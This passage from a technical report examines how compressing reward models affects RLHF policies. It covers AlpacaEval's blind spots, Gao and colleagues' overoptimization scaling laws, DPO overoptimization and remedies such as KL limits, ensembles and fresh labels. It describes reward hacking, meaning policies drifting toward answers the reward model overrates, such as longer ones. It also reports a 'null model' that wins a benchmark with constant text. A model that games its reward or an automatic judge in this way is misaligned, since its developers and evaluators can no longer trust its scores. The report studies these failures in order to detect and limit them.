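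Part of the Qwen policy's gain may also have come from shortening its answers. Before training, they were about 50% longer than the baseline's, which averaged 2,049 characters, and the length correction lowered the policy's win rate by 10 points. GRPO shortened the answers by 44% and raised the length-controlled win rate by 17.7 points, but the raw win rate by only 2.8. A reward for answers of about 2,000 characters might have produced some of the length-controlled gain, so a length-only control would be especially informative.

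The comparison between the algorithms also depends heavily on which win rate is used. GRPO's gain was 82% of DPPO's by the length-controlled win rate but 27% by the raw one. If GRPO's gain had come from a compressed reward model and DPPO's from the original, the first figure would suggest a modest loss from compression and the second a severe one. The developer should decide in advance which win rate to rely on.

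### Gaps in the test

**Harmful requests.** The AlpacaEval developers warn that the test does not measure the risks a model could pose, and advise against using it to decide whether to release one. Its prompts are mostly ordinary requests, so a policy that has become easier to misuse loses few or no points. Such a policy can even gain points, as the one trained with the size rule did in the Delta Learning experiments. The test also has few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it can miss needless refusals that occur mainly on those questions.

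**Factual accuracy.** The judge has no access to sources, so it can check answers only against what it learned in training. The developers note that automatic judges may favour style over factuality, and that the crowd workers whose choices they used to check the judges often did too. Agreement with those workers therefore doesn't prove that a judge detects errors. If a compressed reward model could no longer distinguish correct dates from wrong ones but still recognised clear and friendly writing, a policy trained with it might score the same as one trained with the uncompressed model.

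Every AlpacaEval prompt is a single message, so the score doesn't show whether a policy remembers an instruction from ten messages earlier or gives in when the user repeats a false claim. A small reward model could plausibly be worse at judging these cases, because it has to relate an answer to a long conversation.

Failures on rare prompts barely change an AlpacaEval score. If compression made the policy fail completely on 2% of prompts, its win rate would fall from 40% to about 39.2%, which is less than half a standard error. A problem that affects one request in a thousand has a 45% chance of not appearing in the 805 prompts. Even a developer who read every answer and found no failures could only conclude that the true rate was probably below 0.4%.

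An AlpacaEval score describes one checkpoint, so it cannot show the effect of stronger optimization. The compressed and original reward models may produce equally good policies after a short training run but very different ones after a longer run, which gives the policy more time to find answers that the reward model overrates. Qi, Zhou and colleagues found a decline only because they tested several checkpoints.

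**Answers that exploit the judge.** A policy can score highly without responding to the prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the user asks. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, higher than that of any policy in the table above. The researchers wrote the text without access to the test prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not prevent the attack. They call for defences against cheating, but it is unclear whether the AlpacaEval project has added any.

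A policy is unlikely to find such a text by accident, since it normally trains against a reward model, not the AlpacaEval judge. The risk is greater if a developer distilled the reward model from the same judge, because the two may share weaknesses. Reading a few dozen answers would reveal a constant response but could miss subtler tricks, such as unjustified confidence.

### Choosing additional tests

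Some of these gaps are easier to check on the reward model than on the policy. RewardBench 2 includes sections on factuality and safety, and a developer can run it on the original and compressed reward models before training a policy. Comparing scores by section matters more than comparing averages, because a large loss in one section can be hard to see in the average. Decision churn adds information about pairs on which the two models disagree, but the developer still has to test the trained policies.

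The most direct way to check the judge is to have people compare answers from the two trained policies without knowing which policy wrote which. At the rate the AlpacaEval developers paid, $300 per thousand judgements, one judgement on each of 805 prompts would cost about $240. The developer has to convert the tolerated loss against the baseline into a win rate between the two policies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a fall from 40% to 36.8% against the baseline corresponds to a 46.6% win rate for the compressed model's policy against the other. Crowd workers may miss factual errors for the same reasons as the judge, so factual answers need reviewers who can check them.

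The table lists a test for each gap. Tests of trained policies should also include the starting policy and at least one policy trained with a simple control.

| What AlpacaEval can miss | Test that covers it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model errors in particular domains | RewardBench 2, section by section, and decision churn | Original and compressed reward models, before training |
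| Compliance with harmful requests | A safety suite with direct harmful requests and jailbreaks | Share of harmful requests each policy fulfils |
| Needless refusals | XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Share of harmless requests each policy refuses |
| Factual errors | Questions with known answers, and expert checks of longer answers | Share of wrong claims, counting refusals to answer separately |
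| Failure to follow exact instructions | IFEval | Share of checkable instructions each policy obeys |
| Problems in long conversations | Conversations of ten or more messages, with early instructions that still apply later | Share of conversations in which each policy keeps to them |
| Rare failures | Several hundred prompts for each rare but important type of request | Failure rate for each type, not the overall average |
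| Decline under stronger optimization | Several checkpoints from longer runs, at matching KL divergences | Judgements by people or by a larger, independent reward model |
| Biases of the judge | Blind human comparison, and a second judge from another model family | Direct win rate between the two trained policies |
| Losses of a few points | At least 1,500 prompts and several training seeds | Upper limit of the loss against the limit set in advance |

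## Where compression is expected to break down

A compressed reward model can pass a short test and still fail when a policy trains against it for longer. Every reward model overrates some answers, and searching harder for high scores turns up more of those answers. This search effort, called optimization pressure, grows with the number of samples in best-of-N selection and with the length of training in reinforcement learning. If compression adds errors, they should therefore do more harm as the pressure rises.

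### How the loss grows with optimization pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models built on GPT-3. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, as the gold reward model. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy for each proxy's score, using either best-of-N selection or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored those answers with the gold model.

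Training small models on a large model's labels is the simplest form of distillation, though Gao and colleagues did not present their work as compression. Their smallest proxy has 2,000 times fewer parameters than its teacher, the gold reward model. The experiment is therefore close to the ideal one, with two gaps. Gao and colleagues trained no policy on the gold model's own scores, so the retained gain cannot be calculated from their results. The gold model's scores were also the only measure of how good the trained policies were.

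They described the results using $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. In best-of-N selection, KL is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ depends only on the number of samples. The gain in gold reward, $R$, followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

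The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. (This $\beta$ is a fitted number, not the KL coefficient that is also written $\beta$.) Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. In best-of-N selection, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. In reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta$ times that distance.

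Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then checked it with up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$ under both methods, and $\alpha$ hardly depended on size in reinforcement learning. A smaller reward model therefore gives a lower peak, and the policy reaches it sooner.

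An invented example shows what this means for a test of compression. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 for both reward models, and $\beta$ is 0.1 for the original and 0.2 for the compressed one:

| Samples (N) | $d$ | Gold reward, original | Gold reward, compressed | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 91% |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 78% |
| About 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 67% |
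| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |

The compressed model gives about 9% less gold reward than the original with 4 samples, a difference a typical test could easily miss, and about 22% less with 64 samples. At $d = 5$, where the original's gold reward peaks, the compressed model gives no gold reward.

No system would sample 200 billion answers, so best-of-N selection never reaches the collapse in this example. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous because it can move a policy much further. The peak gold reward under reinforcement learning is also more sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the peak from 3.1 to 1.8 and moves it from $d = 10.3$ to $d = 4.5$. A compressed model can therefore pass a test at low optimization pressure and still fail at higher pressure, so a developer should test at the highest pressure the system will apply. The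 test also has to use the same optimization method as the system, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for a similar improvement.

### Random noise and systematic errors

The type of error matters as well as the amount. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and both average zero. Picking the answer with the highest score then partly picks lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward is a fixed share of the proxy's score:

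$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the gold reward rises 80% as much as the policy's score does, and more optimization pressure never makes the policy's answers worse.

A decline requires errors that grow as the policy moves into unfamiliar text. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of $\beta$. If they are right, evenly spread rounding noise from quantization should be less dangerous than losing the ability to recognise strange, bad answers. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a quantized reward model.

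One question from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows such an error. From 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Single questions don't follow the formulas neatly, and from 30,000 samples the proxy picked an answer about a pothole, which raised the gold score to 0.55.

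### When preference data is the limit

A reward model can also fall short because it was trained on too few preference comparisons, and then a larger one may be no better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out that if a reward model is trained on $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the gain the data can support grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

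In their simplified model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt. The gain over the starting policy, $\Delta$, then has an upper limit:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof combines two arguments, the first of which concerns the KL budget. A policy that ignores the rewards gets an average answer, and to do better it has to shift probability towards good answers. Every such shift uses some of the KL budget, and with normally distributed rewards, a KL divergence of $K$ can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

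The second argument concerns the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside the data yields only an average reward. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the $2pM$ answers. The largest of $n$ independent normal values exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ on average, and here $n = 2pM$. This limit and the one from the first argument both apply, so the lower of the two bounds the policy's expected reward.

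Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. $M$ comparisons are enough to rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers completely by comparing every pair. A policy that randomly draws about $e^K$ of the suitable answers and picks the highest-ranked one achieves the same growth, up to a constant factor.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Each proxy learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, almost the same as $\log M$ (99.0%) and more than $\sqrt{M}$ (80.3%). For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. They used best-of-N selection and reweighted sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

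The law implies that more data helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The law also implies that $K$ should grow no faster than $\log(pM)$, which is about 11.5 with 100,000 relevant comparisons. Nobody knows $p$, so a developer can't calculate a KL budget from the law alone.

The law is encouraging for compression because its upper bound does not depend on the size of the reward model. If data is the limiting factor, a small model that learns everything that can be learned from the comparisons will do as well as a larger one. But the law does not predict how close a small model will come to the bound, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ can fit well at every model size even if smaller proxies gain less throughout.

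In distillation, a large reward model can label as many pairs as a developer can afford to score, so the student need not run short of data about its teacher. But the teacher learned from a limited number of human judgements, and more labels from it add no information about what people prefer.

### When size still matters

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a clear effect of size among models trained on the same labels. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, used it to label about 21,800 more pairs, and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. They then used each judge to train policies through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers during training and the judge labels them.

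The researchers had the gold judge compare the policies' stories and converted the results into Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the five best checkpoints averaged 1,467 points with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion one and 1,630 with a 14-billion one. These judges give a verdict without reasoning first. Across all runs with judges of this type, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 69% of comparisons.

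Tao and Li found almost no effect of size when models labelled a fixed set of pairs. The difference may come from optimization pressure. In online DPO, the policy learns from the judge's earlier verdicts, so it can move towards answers that the judge overrates, which cannot happen when the pairs are fixed. The weakness of Tao and Li's policy may also have contributed.

Accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted which judge would train the better policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but the policies they trained had the lower peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

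These ratings come from a model, which limits what they show about writing quality. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, the apparently better stories won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one highly rated set, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. Human readers would probably object to that repetition, so a gold judge can miss overoptimization that its students also miss.

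### Overoptimization in DPO

Ordinary DPO uses no separate reward model during training, but the policy can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven levels of KL control, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. Under weak KL control, the largest model often performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

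The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well when the win rate replaced the gold reward.

Smaller models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each model's implicit reward could be explained by answer length. Length explained clearly more of it for the smallest model than for the other two, and more when training kept the model close to its starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest features in the data. A penalty on length changed the results but did not prevent overoptimization.

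This is only indirect evidence about compression, because in DPO the policy is its own reward model, so both changed size together. If a small separate reward model behaves the same way, compression would make its scores depend more on answer length. A developer can check this before training a policy by scoring the same answers with the original and compressed models and comparing how strongly each set of scores correlates with length.

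Overoptimization can also arise because preference data cover so few of the possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One person preferred the first to the second, and another preferred the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between these two answers minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that puts all of its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

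### Other expected breaking points

The table ranks the other expected breaking points from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

| Breaking point | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls | Quantization mostly reverses decisions with small margins | Whether these reversals harm a trained policy |
| Adversarial answers | Quantization changes how often persuasive wrong answers win | Whether a policy in training would find such answers |
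| Breadth across domains | A small generalist did much worse than specialists of the same size | Whether small size was the cause |
| Safety-relevant distinctions | Some small reward models judge harmlessness no better than chance | Whether compression damages safety more than other abilities |
| Prompts unlike the training data | A shortened classifier changed far more decisions on unfamiliar data | Whether reward models do the same |

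**Close calls.** In all 30 combinations of model and method that Shewale and colleagues tested, at least 89% of the changed decisions had an original margin of less than two standard deviations of the rounding noise. Many of these changes were corrections. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model under INT4-RTN, quantization reversed 16.1% of the correct decisions in this range and 30.7% of the wrong ones. Compression is thus almost certain to change some close calls, but the net loss of correct decisions is much smaller than the number of changes.

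**Adversarial answers.** Direct tests show that quantization harms some models' judgments and improves others'. Under the same quantization method, the generative judge Qwen2.5-7B had 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones, while Mistral-7B had 61 harmful and 125 helpful. A better method also avoids much of the damage. With GPTQ instead of INT4-RTN, the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked a persuasive wrong solution first on 7.0% of problems, about one percentage point more than before quantization.

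The information-bottleneck experiment and the weak performance of TinyRM's generalist model suggest that a small reward model has trouble covering many domains at once, but the smallest Skywork model is a counterexample. Nobody has shown how a policy changes when its reward model no longer covers a domain.

**Safety-relevant distinctions.** Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and tested them on 500 pairs. A model with 1.1 billion parameters picked the preferred answer 51.2% of the time, one with 1.4 billion 48.0%, and one with 0.5 billion 38.6%. The last figure is about five standard errors below chance, so the 0.5-billion model had learned something systematically wrong. The same base model reached 65.8% on helpfulness.

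Size alone can't explain these failures, because Afzali and colleagues' labellers were no larger and did clearly better on Anthropic's data. Fu and Xue's results do show that a model can have an acceptable score for helpfulness and a useless one for safety, so a developer should measure the two separately.

Compression is expected to break down on **prompts unlike the training data**. The best measurement of this comes from Laya, a classifier that Khan and Tiwari shortened. Even after distillation, the shortened version changed about five times as many decisions on unfamiliar data as on familiar data. But Laya does not judge preferences, so the evidence for this case is the weakest of the five.

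None of these results establishes a general ratio beyond which compression fails. Gao and colleagues' coefficients changed smoothly over a thousandfold range of sizes, but two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters were hardly better than guessing. That threshold applies to one architecture and one training set, and policies trained with proxies far above it were already reaching lower peaks. A ratio of 175 might be safe for labelling a fixed set of pairs once but too high for a long PPO run.

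### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a smaller KL budget, so that optimization stops before the gold reward falls. A developer can strengthen the KL penalty or end training earlier. Gao and colleagues found that both had the same effect, since policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold reward with or without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

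A smaller budget prevents the decline but does not restore the lost gain. In the invented best-of-N example, the compressed model's best result is 1.25, compared with 2.5 for the original. A budget can also be too small. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points, and the weakest control they tried gave the best result. A developer can find the right stopping point by scoring a few hundred answers from each checkpoint with the original reward model.

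**Ensembles.** An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the average or the lowest score. A bad answer then scores well only if several models overrate it. Using several models gives up part of the compression, since four models that are each 175 times smaller than the original are together only about 44 times smaller.

Merging avoids this overhead. In Fu and Xue's method, a developer copies some layers of a small reward model several times, trains the copies to specialise, and averages them back into a single model of the original size. They tested it with PPO, using models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as proxies and a reward model based on Llama-3-8B as the gold standard. With an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed while the proxy's score kept rising. With the merged model,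 the gold reward declined only slightly near the end and stayed higher than with ensembles of four.

The answers improved only modestly. A GPT-4.1 nano judge preferred the policy trained with the merged reward model in 36.4% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 23.3%, with ties in the rest. Against the starting policy, the merged model's policy won 32.3% of comparisons and lost 27.8%, so PPO had achieved little even with the better reward model. Neither ensembles nor merging can remove an error that all the component models share. Distilled models are especially likely to share errors if they learned from the same teacher.

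**Re-scoring close calls.** In Shewale and colleagues' best-of-32 experiment, passing close calls to a larger model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Re-scoring with the small model's own 16-bit version, instead of a larger model, recovered 0.79 of the 0.99 points lost to quantization. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a 2025 paper, extends the idea to policy training. Sending uncertain pairs to a strong language model improved both preference accuracy and the trained policies more than sending the same number of random pairs.

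The saving depends on how well the small model's confidence predicts its accuracy. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a test in which fast judges passed uncertain pairs to a stronger language model. On LLMBar, the combined system came within one point of the stronger judge's accuracy, but it sent that judge 80% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, another hard benchmark, it sent 67% and was still five points short. Re-scoring only the uncertain pairs also misses confident mistakes, which are the ones a policy tends to find during training. A developer should therefore also re-score a random sample and some of the highest-scoring answers.

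**Fresh labels.** A developer can also pause training, collect new judgements on the policy's current answers, and update the reward model. This directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar text. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of dividing a run into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 10$, a single round gives a gold reward of 0.8 and four rounds give 6.3. A better reward model with $\beta = 0.3$ gives 3.1 in a single round, so fresh labels could in theory more than make up for a smaller model. This benefit is large enough to doubt. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Fresh labels also do not change the losses captured by $\alpha$.

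After compression, the original reward model can supply the new labels. Four rounds of 10,000 pairs each require 80,000 scores from the original model. In a training run that scores a million answers, this is 8% of the scoring it would have done without compression. These labels can bring the compressed model back towards the original, but only new human judgements can correct the original's mistakes.
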